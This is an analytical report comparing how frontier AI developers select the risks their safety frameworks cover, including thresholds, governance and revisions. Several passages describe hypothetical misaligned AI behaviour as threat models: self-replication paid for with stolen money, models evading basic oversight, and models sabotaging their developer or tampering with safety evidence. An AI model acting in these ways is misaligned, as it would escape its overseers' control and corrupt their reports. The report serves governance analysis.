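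Autonomous replication is a Research Category. If OpenAI discovered that a new model could copy itself to outside servers and pay for them with stolen money, the framework would require only that the Safety Advisory Group consider whether the evidence justifies a change in OpenAI's practices or in the framework. OpenAI could still choose to delay the model. If autonomous replication were a Tracked Category and this ability counted as High, OpenAI would have to hold the model back until its safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI plans to respond to autonomous replication by starting to track it, but does not say how much of the ability would trigger that step.

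### Who can move a category

Moving a capability from one list to the other requires changing the framework. As with a release decision, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone they designate, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. It can make decisions without the group, which in OpenAI's words has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but only the board itself can reverse a decision.

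OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. Outside experts can advise but have no vote, and the people who interpret words like "plausible" and "feasible" all work for OpenAI or sit on its board. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish how it judged a capability on each of the five tests or to name the capabilities it rejected, and outsiders usually see only the resulting list.

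### The revision announced in August 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no models at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. As far as the public record shows, it had such a model before it updated the framework. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be rated Critical. Eleven days later, on 18 August, it announced that it would "evolve" the framework. When OpenAI confirmed the rating in September, two days before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it still used the April 2025 cybersecurity threshold almost word for word.

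The August announcement contains little about the choice of risks. OpenAI wants the revised framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment, and to better reflect what future models can do and the environments they work in. It gave no date and did not mention the five tests. OpenAI's 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, has a similar emphasis, with sections on research, internal deployment and external deployment rather than on biology or cyberattacks.

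A framework built around these stages could make the list of categories matter less. OpenAI already monitors all of Astra's tool use for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. It adopted this monitoring because of a cyber rating, but the monitoring could also catch a model trying to replicate itself, even though self-replication is only a Research Category. It would be less useful against harms from ordinary conversations, such as persuasion.

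No third version of the Preparedness Framework was known as of 5 December 2026. The Astra system card uses the three Tracked Categories of April 2025, which suggests that the main list has not changed. The card is weaker evidence about the five tests, because OpenAI uses them to choose categories and need not repeat them when it rates a model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) describes the framework as 29 pages long, but the April 2025 file has 21 numbered pages. OpenAI may have added material without announcing a new version, or the reporter may have counted differently. OpenAI has not announced any change to the five tests, so they appear to remain in force.

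## Google DeepMind's selection by paths to severe harm

Google DeepMind selects risks by starting from paths to severe harm, a method that dates from version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The wording of the method has changed only slightly over three revisions, but the list of risks has changed each time. Google DeepMind has not published tests like Meta's four or OpenAI's five.

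### From domains to thresholds

Under the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026), Google DeepMind first surveys a wide range of risks, using its own risk catalogues, its staff's expertise and outside research. It then selects the domains where it thinks significant or severe risks "may be most likely to arise". Within each domain, it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines one or more Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). Each CCL is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by such a path.

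Because Google DeepMind looks for the "minimal" capabilities that each path to severe harm requires, it can draw conclusions from a low test result. If a model lacks one of those capabilities, nobody can use it to complete that path. The company therefore treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable for further development and release. This reasoning covers only the paths the company has found, and it works only if the company has correctly judged what each one requires.

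Google DeepMind chooses which domains to cover before it analyses paths to harm to set the thresholds. The choice depends on a judgement about likelihood, and the company publishes the chosen domains without the ranking behind them. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about the first version of the framework, Google DeepMind researcher Mary Phuong described its seven threat models as "particularly likely and particularly tractable to address". The framework does not mention tractability. If the company did select for it, it could have left out a likely risk because that risk was hard to address.

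### Biological weapons as an example

In 2024 the company described two paths to a biological catastrophe. In one, an amateur wants to use a known biological threat. Non-experts cannot use many of these threats because they do not know how much harm each could do or how to obtain and use it. A model could provide that knowledge through plausible attack strategies or detailed instructions, so the company set a threshold at the point where a model could significantly help a non-expert develop a known threat.

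On the other path, an expert with at least a PhD wants to create a new biological threat. Very few biological agents can cause exceptionally large harm, and a model that helped an expert enhance one, or find another as dangerous, would make a very severe attack or accident more likely. The second threshold was therefore the ability to significantly help an expert develop a novel threat.

Version 2.0 replaced both thresholds with a single one for all CBRN weapons, covering help to a "low-resourced actor" who wanted to cause mass casualties. Since version 3.0, it has covered actors with low to medium resources. The company did not explain why it dropped the separate threshold for experts and novel agents, which OpenAI and Anthropic both cover explicitly. The current wording may still cover a skilled scientist on a small budget. The company tests models against "reference scenarios", but the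 framework does not list them, so a reader cannot tell whether any involves a novel agent.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows more clearly how the company applies its method. The company drew its scenarios from published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement. It estimated the harm in each scenario to decide which to prioritise, though it calls these estimates highly uncertain because historical data is scarce. For one set of tests, experts divided each scenario into stages and wrote down what a person could learn about each stage from the internet alone. They then tried to get Gemini 3 Pro to help an attacker get further than that.

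In biology, chemistry and radiology, Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time by pulling public information together, and its answers lacked the detail an attacker would need. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and usable but added little to what was already on the web. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised laboratory trial that compared novices who had AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices who had only the internet. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the CBRN level.

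Google DeepMind counts only harm beyond a baseline without generative AI, much as OpenAI does in its "net new" test. However, OpenAI uses its test to decide whether to list a risk, while Google DeepMind uses the baseline to decide whether a model has reached a threshold in a domain it already lists.

Outsiders would struggle to apply the current threshold. A model reaches it by adding expected harm "at severe scale", and expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. For example, if a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, it adds 20 expected deaths a year. The framework does not make clear whether the 20 expected deaths or the 10,000 deaths in the attack would have to be severe, and it gives no figure for "severe". It describes the result a model would have to bring about, but it does not list the minimal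 capabilities that the method is supposed to identify and leaves those to the company's tests.

### Four versions of the list

Version 1.0 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. Version 3.1 covers CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain for machine-learning research and misalignment (the risk of a model acting against its operators' intentions). The company gave reasons for some of the changes in between:

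| Version | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | Widened biosecurity to CBRN | None |
| 2.0 | Removed autonomy | A new section covers most of the risk, and the rest needs no heightened deployment safeguards |
| 2.0 | Added deceptive alignment as an exploratory section | The first version was mostly about misuse, and the field should prepare for the possibility |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation | Builds on the company's research into manipulation |
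| 3.0 | Moved machine-learning research out of misuse | Such models also bring misalignment risks |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Merged misalignment with machine-learning research | None |

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) broadened its coverage from biosecurity to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. In 2024 the company had already named the three additional risks as candidates for inclusion, and it was testing its models for them. Neither the framework nor the accompanying post, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), explains what had changed. Because all four kinds of weapon share one threshold, readers also cannot tell whether the company found a separate path to severe harm for each. OpenAI split the same group two months later, and so had to take a position on nuclear weapons.

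A footnote to version 2.0 explains why Google DeepMind removed the autonomy domain, which had covered models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. The company wrote that most of the advanced risk now fell under its new section on deceptive alignment, the risk of a model deliberately undermining human control. The remaining risk was that someone would misuse an autonomous model. The company's threat models suggested that this risk would require no heightened deployment safeguards, and that level 2 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, would be enough to protect the model's weights.

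The argument about misuse implies that a risk does not need a place on the list if reaching the threshold would not change how the company handles the model. The company has not stated this selection criterion elsewhere. It is sensible, and it differs from all five of OpenAI's because a risk could be plausible and severe and still fail it. The part of the argument about security is weak on its own, though, because Version 2.0 recommended the same level 2 for its CBRN and cyber thresholds, and both domains stayed on the list.

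Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) added harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the addition puts into practice the company's research on how generative AI manipulates people. This helps explain why the company could add the domain, but not why it ranks manipulation among the most likely severe risks. The framework still describes research on severe manipulation as "nascent", so immature science evidently does not keep a risk off Google DeepMind's list, though it can keep one off Meta's or OpenAI's.

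The same version gave machine-learning research its own section. Flynn and colleagues explained that models able to speed up AI research might act in ways nobody directed, and that developers would probably build them into the process of making and deploying other models. The 3.1 change log records that this risk was merged with misalignment but gives no reason. An analyst at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, presumes in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) that the two risks have similar threat models and need similar safeguards.

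### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). A model at a CCL may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it has no safeguards, while a model at a TCL may pose a heightened risk of significant but not severe harm. In an April 2026 addition to the post by Flynn and colleagues, the company said it wanted to spot less extreme risks sooner. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five CCLs and two TCLs in version 3.1.

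The CBRN tracked level covers the same attackers as the critical level, but attacks with smaller consequences. The other tracked level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, belongs to the domain of machine-learning research and misalignment. A model reaches this level if it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a significant loss of human control.

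Tracked levels differ from alert thresholds, which Google DeepMind sets slightly below each critical level as an early warning that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. A tracked level marks a danger that matters in itself, even if models never become more capable.

| | Alert threshold | Tracked Capability Level | Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it marks | A critical level may be near | Possible significant harm | Possible severe harm |
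| Domains | All four | CBRN; machine-learning research and misalignment | All four |
| Main response | Assess how close the model is and prepare a response plan | Assess the risk that remains with safeguards, and reduce it if necessary | The same, plus a safety case and a recommended security level |

A safety case is a checkable argument that the company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind requires one only for critical levels.

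The exploratory sections of versions 2.0 and 3.0 included a critical level with a different name but almost the same definition as the stealth level. In version 3.0 the company called that level illustrative and did not tie any release decision to it. Version 3.1 moved it to the lower tier, which suggests a milder danger, but strengthened the obligations. The company must now judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that reaches this level or uses it internally for high-risk work.

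Google DeepMind has not explained why cyberattacks and manipulation have no tracked levels, but says it may add more tracked levels as its threat modelling develops. For now, a model could make moderately damaging cyberattacks much easier without reaching any level that requires safeguards under the framework. Google DeepMind was applying the two existing tracked levels by October 2026, when its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included separate tracked and critical assessments for CBRN and for loss of control.

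A Tracked Capability Level (TCL) in Google DeepMind's framework is a single threshold within a risk domain, and it concerns harms that fall short of severe. OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are whole areas of capability, so their closest equivalents in Google DeepMind's framework are the risk domains. If OpenAI stopped tracking cybersecurity, it would lose both of its cyber thresholds, whereas Google DeepMind could delete the CBRN tracked level and still have CBRN on its list, with the critical level intact.

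### What a missing risk means

Readers can use OpenAI's five tests to work out which one an untracked risk, such as slow investment fraud, probably failed, but they cannot work out why Google DeepMind left a risk off its list. Physical autonomy, for example, is one of Meta's emerging risks but is not a domain in Google DeepMind's framework. The company may have found no foreseeable path from AI-operated drones to severe harm, or found one but thought it less likely than the paths in its four domains. It may have decided that ordinary safeguards are enough, as it did for the misuse of autonomous models. It may also never have examined the risk.

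The reader can infer only that the company does not currently count physical autonomy among the areas where significant or severe risks are most likely. A risk could be both possible and catastrophic and still be left off the list because others seem more likely. Google does not necessarily ignore the risks it leaves out, since it deals with risks outside the framework under its general AI principles. Google DeepMind says it keeps looking for further domains and reviews the framework at least once a year, but the framework does not list the risks the company considered and rejected.

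Critics of the list can still argue that the company overlooked a path to severe harm or misjudged how likely one is. This is arguably a better debate than one about the wording of a test, but critics don't know how likely the company thinks the listed risks are.

The company has not mapped the paths to harm in detail for every risk on the list. For cyberattacks, it studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts to estimate the cost of each stage. For machine-learning research, it considered the scenarios too abstract and unprecedented to model in numbers, so it set the thresholds by overall judgement. For manipulation, it concentrated on the high-risk areas that its experts considered "least remote".

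The lack of fixed tests makes Google DeepMind's method more flexible. A slow harm that people could remedy fails OpenAI's timing test, however serious it is. Google DeepMind expects harm from manipulation to build up slowly and thinks society could defend itself, but it lists the risk anyway. It later treats the slow pace as a reason not to require very costly security for the model's weights.

### Safeguards in proportion to severity

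Google DeepMind argues that it should address risks in proportion to their severity. Strict safeguards can slow innovation and limit access to useful models, so the company wants to reserve the strictest for the capabilities that could do the most damage. Flynn and colleagues gave this reason for redefining the critical levels in version 3.0 to identify threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies".

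The recommended security levels follow the same principle. Version 3.1 recommends level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to reach far more dangerous capabilities. For a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, it recommends level 2+, which is level 2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company reasons that defenders could automate too, so the benefit of higher security probably does not justify the harm to innovation.

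The redefinition also affected which models triggered an alert. Under version 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for CBRN, and for a time the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. Version 3.0 tied the threshold more closely to real-world harm, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, though the company kept safeguards as a precaution. Seven months after version 3.0, the company added the CBRN tracked level. It may have wanted to catch models that the narrower critical level would miss, but it has not said so.

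Proportionality is hard for outsiders to check, because the framework gives no figures for "significant" or "severe" harm and the company does the weighing itself. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind takes other companies' models into account. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if an equally capable public model has weaker safeguards. That may be true of any single release, but safeguards could weaken everywhere if all developers reasoned this way. Google DeepMind partly acknowledges this problem when it writes that some of its safeguards would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection.

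## Anthropic's reasons for the risks in its Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, it had no other company's list of risks to work from. Anthropic recalled in February 2026 that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" at the time. It wrote the policy to deal with risks that did not exist yet but might emerge quickly. For more than two years, it justified each risk on its list separately. It published general criteria for choosing risks only in February 2026, in an appendix to a separate report.

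### Version 1.0 and its placeholder

In version 1.0, Anthropic defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. OpenAI later chose similar figures for severe harm. Anthropic thought such devastation could come from people deliberately misusing a model, for instance to make a biological weapon, or from a model acting on its own against its designers' intentions.

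Like OpenAI's later tests, this definition set a minimum size for the harm and excluded harms that would have happened anyway. It had no timing test, but it required the model to cause the damage directly, so slow social changes to which AI only contributed were hard to include.

Anthropic made conditional promises that tied the risks to sets of safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline and ASL-3 was for more dangerous models. Anthropic deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about what models at those levels could do. GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

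One trigger for stricter safeguards was a model's ability to replicate itself. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it included this ability in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it developed a better sense of the threats. Self-replication was therefore a placeholder. Starting with one was reasonable, since an unnecessary threshold only leads to some extra caution, but it makes the first list of triggers poor evidence of what Anthropic considered most dangerous.

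### Thresholds, a checkpoint and a list for investigation

Version 2.0 (October 2024) introduced formal Capability Thresholds, each with safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place once a model crossed it. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as Anthropic's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, so crossing a threshold could delay a model's training or deployment.

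Only CBRN weapons and AI research had formal thresholds. Anthropic's main worry about weapons was that a model might help people with modest resources and expertise. It added AI research in version 2.0 because models that significantly advanced AI development could bring "rapid, unpredictable advances in AI", possibly faster than the company could evaluate the dangers. It also thought this ability might be an early warning that models could automate research in other fields.

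In the same version, Anthropic replaced its threshold for self-replication with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but stricter standards would no longer apply automatically. Anthropic had concluded that the level of self-replication it first considered did not require ASL-3. Google DeepMind made a similar argument four months later, when it removed the autonomy domain from its framework.

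Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation. It thought they could pose serious risks, but did not yet know where to set the threshold or which safeguards a model beyond it would need. It also thought stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same capabilities. Anthropic did not list persuasion at all, because it considered the capability too poorly understood to include in its commitments.

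Anthropic could make a capability a formal threshold only if it could specify both the level at which the capability became dangerous and how the company should respond. It could specify neither for cyber operations. Self-replication had a level, but Anthropic no longer thought that level called for stricter safeguards. The policy requires both because it is made up of conditional promises, which need a condition and a response. This standard is a poor measure of how large a risk is, since a very dangerous capability could remain under investigation because nobody had worked out the right response.

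In March 2025, version 2.1 added thresholds within the two existing subjects. One covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic also split the AI research threshold into one for automating entry-level research work and another for dramatically accelerating AI progress. It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It upgraded them in May 2025, when it activated ASL-3 for some models, but the changelog records no new or revised threshold until the rewrite nine months later.

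Anthropic's AI research threshold covered both very fast progress and the risk of models acting against the company, which Anthropic later treated as separate risks. In May 2025, when Anthropic explained why it did not need to guard against sophisticated insiders, it wrote that the threat at the lower AI research level was mainly that models would sabotage the company from within, and less that someone would steal the model.

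### Why the thresholds proved hard to apply

Anthropic had hoped to use the thresholds to persuade other developers and governments to act. When a model reached one, the company would apply the safeguards and then use its test results to make the case. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that this had largely failed, in part because it found the levels it had set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

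Anthropic's main example was biology. Its models had begun to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic looked for better evidence, including by supporting an extensive laboratory trial. The results remained ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

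Since version 2.0, Anthropic had needed an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. When this uncertainty prevented it from making that case, it applied the safeguards as a precaution. Governments and rival companies had made no such promise. Anthropic could tell them only that it could not rule out a danger, which is a weak argument for costly measures across an industry.

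Anthropic had similar trouble judging whether its models had crossed the threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. To avoid relying on those judgements alone, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy two weeks after the Opus 4.6 announcement.

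Besides ambiguity, Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite included governments' slow movement on AI safety and the possibility that one company could not achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. It cited RAND, which had judged the highest of its own five security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them easily, but thought this would undermine the point of the policy.

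Anthropic changed how it used thresholds but still covers biological weapons and automated research, two risks for which the thresholds had failed. It has kept risks for which it admits its tests are largely inconclusive, whereas OpenAI can decline to track a risk if it cannot construct good tests for it.

Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it kept clarifying the threshold after the rewrite. In version 3.0, one sign of automated research was that AI would compress two years of progress into one. This could mean either that researchers became twice as productive or that models improved twice as fast, and Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the second. In version 3.4, it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only kept progress at its usual pace when it would otherwise have slowed to half.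 AI would have doubled the rate of progress in that case, but Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of a dramatic acceleration.

The wording may soon be important. According to *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026), Anthropic said in early November that its current models had not crossed the threshold but that future ones might soon. On 19 November, the Swedish news site Techkoll cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy (*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, 2026).

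### The four risks in version 3

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, keeps its structure and sets four thresholds:

| Threshold | What would meet it | Anthropic's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | Individuals and small groups could gain access to weapons of mass harm |
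| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | An attack could be as bad as COVID-19 or worse |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | An organisation relies heavily on a model that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage | The sabotage could irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe |
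| Automated research in key domains | A model fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, top-tier research teams | Fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power |

Anthropic titles this list "Capability or usage threshold", and usage matters most in the third row. A model could meet the threshold in that row without becoming more capable, if an AI company or a government began to rely on it for sensitive work. In the near term, Anthropic expects the danger mainly inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained or tamper with evidence about their safety.

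Listing a risk also commits Anthropic to less than before, since the fullest safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected this move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

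Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy's thresholds and dropped the list of capabilities for investigation, which had included cyber operations. The changelog gives no reason for either change. Its entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, shorter than the entry for any other revision that substantively changed the thresholds, and refers readers to the announcement. The announcement explains at length why Anthropic restructured its commitments, but it does not mention nuclear weapons.

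No version since has added or removed a risk. In version 3.3, released in May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold now depends on whether a model can replace scarce experts, of whom Anthropic thinks there may be hundreds in the world. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help. By contrast, Anthropic seems to have lowered the bar for damage. In February it described this threat as damage far beyond that of COVID-19, but the threat now includes events with comparable consequences.

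Anthropic has also changed what it means by a catastrophe. Version 3.4 uses the term "in its plain meaning" and gives no figures. An attack that killed 5,000 people would have matched the examples in version 1.0, but version 3.4 leaves unclear whether it would count. In a June 2026 legislative proposal, however, Anthropic (2026) recommends a more exact definition, in line with California's statute.

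### The criteria in the Risk Report

Version 3 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to set out in it the criteria by which it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of February, contains the closest thing the company has to a checklist. Anthropic gives priority to a threat model on four grounds:

- It combines high potential damage with a high likelihood of that damage.
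- AI has a clear role in creating risk beyond what other technologies and background conditions already create.
- The scenario survives a comparison with history. Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
- Additional factors favour it. For example, work on this threat may prepare the company for others, or the threat may be hard to detect early and respond to, so that prevention matters more.

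To combine damage with likelihood, Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage and otherwise reasons informally.

Anthropic's case for covering sabotage by AI models shows how its criteria work. The company prioritises forms of sabotage that could make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, for example by raising the probability from 2% to 3%. The added expected harm would be at least half that of the original risk, which puts sabotage close to the largest risks on the list. The role of AI is clear because the model itself does the damage. Anthropic considers the scenario at least plausible once models roughly match its own research scientists, since companies would then probably let them do important technical work with little oversight. It also expects work on sabotage now to give it early experience with problems that will recur in other priority risks.

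The weak point in this argument is the 50% figure, which Anthropic uses to define the kinds of sabotage it worries about most, not to estimate what sabotage would do. The likelihood also depends on models more capable than those Anthropic had at the time. In February the company rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", and none of its four risks higher than low. Anthropic can therefore list a risk without thinking that its current models are very dangerous.

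Several of the criteria resemble OpenAI's tests. The requirement that AI play a clear role is a looser form of "net new", and the concern about early warning serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's timing test. A risk has to pass all of OpenAI's tests, whereas Anthropic weighs its criteria against one another and publishes no minimum score. Anthropic also has no general requirement that a risk be measurable. It covers the threat from novel weapons despite calling it "inherently uncertain", although it tests AI research before other kinds of automated research partly because AI research is easier to assess.

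The hypothetical investment fraud that probably fails OpenAI's timing test would probably rank low by Anthropic's criteria, but no single criterion would rule it out. Its likelihood counts in favor of covering it. However, banks and the police would notice the fraud long before the losses reached their full size, which counts against covering it. The fraud also seems far from the existential threats that Anthropic has in mind.

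Anthropic has a general method, but outsiders can't use it to predict the list. In the report, Anthropic applies the criteria only to the four risks it covers, so readers can't see how close any other risk came to being included. Anthropic also argues that concentrating on a few risks produces more robust safeguards and analyses than "spreading ourselves thin" over many, and that some of this work may carry over to other risks. A risk can therefore be left out because four others seemed more important, as can also happen at Google DeepMind.

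### How a new risk would enter

Anthropic can add a risk that meets its criteria to a Risk Report without changing the policy, because version 3.4 requires each report to cover "at a minimum" the four risks that have thresholds. Internal experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve it and send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

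For a risk added in this way, Anthropic would have to describe the threat, present its evidence and safeguards, and judge how much risk remained. The risk would still have no threshold and no recommended safeguards for the industry. Adding these would require the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to propose a change to the policy, and the board to approve it in consultation with the trust. Removing one of the existing four risks takes the same procedure, so it is harder than adding a new risk to the reports.

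The rules for unreleased models are less flexible. Anthropic must report on a model that it uses only internally if the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models. A model that posed only a new kind of risk would not trigger this duty, even if Anthropic had named that risk in its latest Risk Report.

Outsiders have a limited role in choosing which risks the policy covers. The policy requires an external review only when a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers must say whether they disagree with the report's key claims, but Anthropic does not specifically ask them whether it has left out a risk. If a law requires Anthropic to address a risk that the RSP does not cover, the company plans to do so in a separate document instead of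 adding the risk to the RSP.

The second regular chance to add a risk came in August 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons among the changes since the previous report. Mowshowitz found that it covered the same subjects as before, namely autonomy, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons. He thought it odd to leave out cyberattacks, though he understood the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own.

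## Amazon, Microsoft, xAI and the other companies that signed in Seoul

Anthropic's policy no longer covers nuclear weapons or cyberattacks. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI cover both, but they say much less about how they chose their risks. All three put nuclear weapons in a single CBRN domain, and none gives a separate reason for including them.

### Amazon's argument for one domain

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 covers CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Amazon wants to focus on severe risks that are "unique to frontier AI models as they scale" and that require specialised evaluations and safeguards. Severity and uniqueness resemble criteria that Meta and OpenAI use. But by requiring specialised evaluations, Amazon looks for risks that ordinary tests would miss, whereas OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can build good tests for it.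 Amazon does not define "severe" or show how each of its domains meets these criteria.

Amazon argues for including only one of its three risk domains, automated research. It thinks automated research could help solve global challenges, but could also speed up the development of models that pose greater CBRN, cyber or other severe risks. The threshold follows the same reasoning, since a model reaches it by replacing human researchers and fully automating the creation of models that will pose severe risk. Automated research is therefore on the list mainly because it could increase the risks in the other two domains. Anthropic also worries that very fast progress could upset the balance of power, whether or not it helps anyone make a weapon.

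Amazon has only one threshold per domain, and the one for automated AI R&D is high. Read literally, it would not cover a model that did 90% of the researchers' work.

For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon asks how much a model adds to "other publicly available research or tools", such as internet search. Those tools could include AI models already on the market, a weakness that Meta removed from its net new test in 2026. However, Amazon uses the comparison only to decide whether a model reaches a threshold, not to remove a domain from its list.

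Amazon's framework does not explicitly exclude any risk. But it defines critical capabilities as those that could significantly harm the public "if misused", which largely excludes a model that acts against its operators on its own. Amazon also omits manipulation without explaining why. For other risks, it points to its broader responsible AI practices. Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, but the February 2025 text still appears to be current.

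### Microsoft's two late additions

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same name as OpenAI's document for regulators, sets two conditions for the capabilities it tracks. Microsoft must believe that the capability could emerge in the short to medium term, and that without mitigation it could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The company looks for new risks through methods that include research, incident monitoring and conversations with outside experts. It then assesses how severe and how likely each risk is, though the framework gives no scale for rating either.

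These conditions allow Microsoft to explain in general terms what it leaves out. It treats longer-term or "more speculative" capabilities as a subject for research, and uses a broader governance programme for risks that depend heavily on how customers use a model, or on laws and norms that vary between regions.

The first version of Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help. A year later Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation. In its change log, Microsoft presents the additions as part of an update that followed the completion of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and new laws in New York and California. Microsoft does not mention any new evidence about either risk in the log.

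Microsoft's framework lists manipulation, although it fits the company's own scheme poorly. Microsoft writes that persuasion-related risks "often stem from specific model deployments and interaction contexts", and it normally handles risks of that kind through its broader programme. It separately prohibits customers from using its AI services to manipulate people.

Microsoft has not set thresholds for the two new domains. It is still researching how to test models for these risks before release and how much risk to accept. In the three older domains, it rates models as low, medium, high or critical, and a high or critical rating leads to further review and mitigations before deployment. For autonomy, a model is rated high if it can do several days of general work by itself, and critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the labour cost. Microsoft must therefore act at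 a level below full automation of AI research, while Amazon has no such level.

Microsoft assesses a model in depth for the risks on its list only if the model first gets frontier-level results on benchmarks of general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. This makes sense for biology and hacking, because a model that is dangerous in those areas would probably do well on such benchmarks. It works less well for manipulation, since a model might be very good at winning people's trust but mediocre at mathematics. Microsoft intends to test for the tracked capabilities more directly as evaluations improve.

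In the deeper assessment, Microsoft may also consider what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. As those models improve, Microsoft could give a new model a lower rating than it would have given an equally capable one a year earlier.

### xAI and the European list

xAI changed its list more visibly than Microsoft did. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), last updated in August of that year, had two categories, malicious use and loss of control. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced it on 31 December, the day before California's law took effect. It kept the two categories and stated that they include catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

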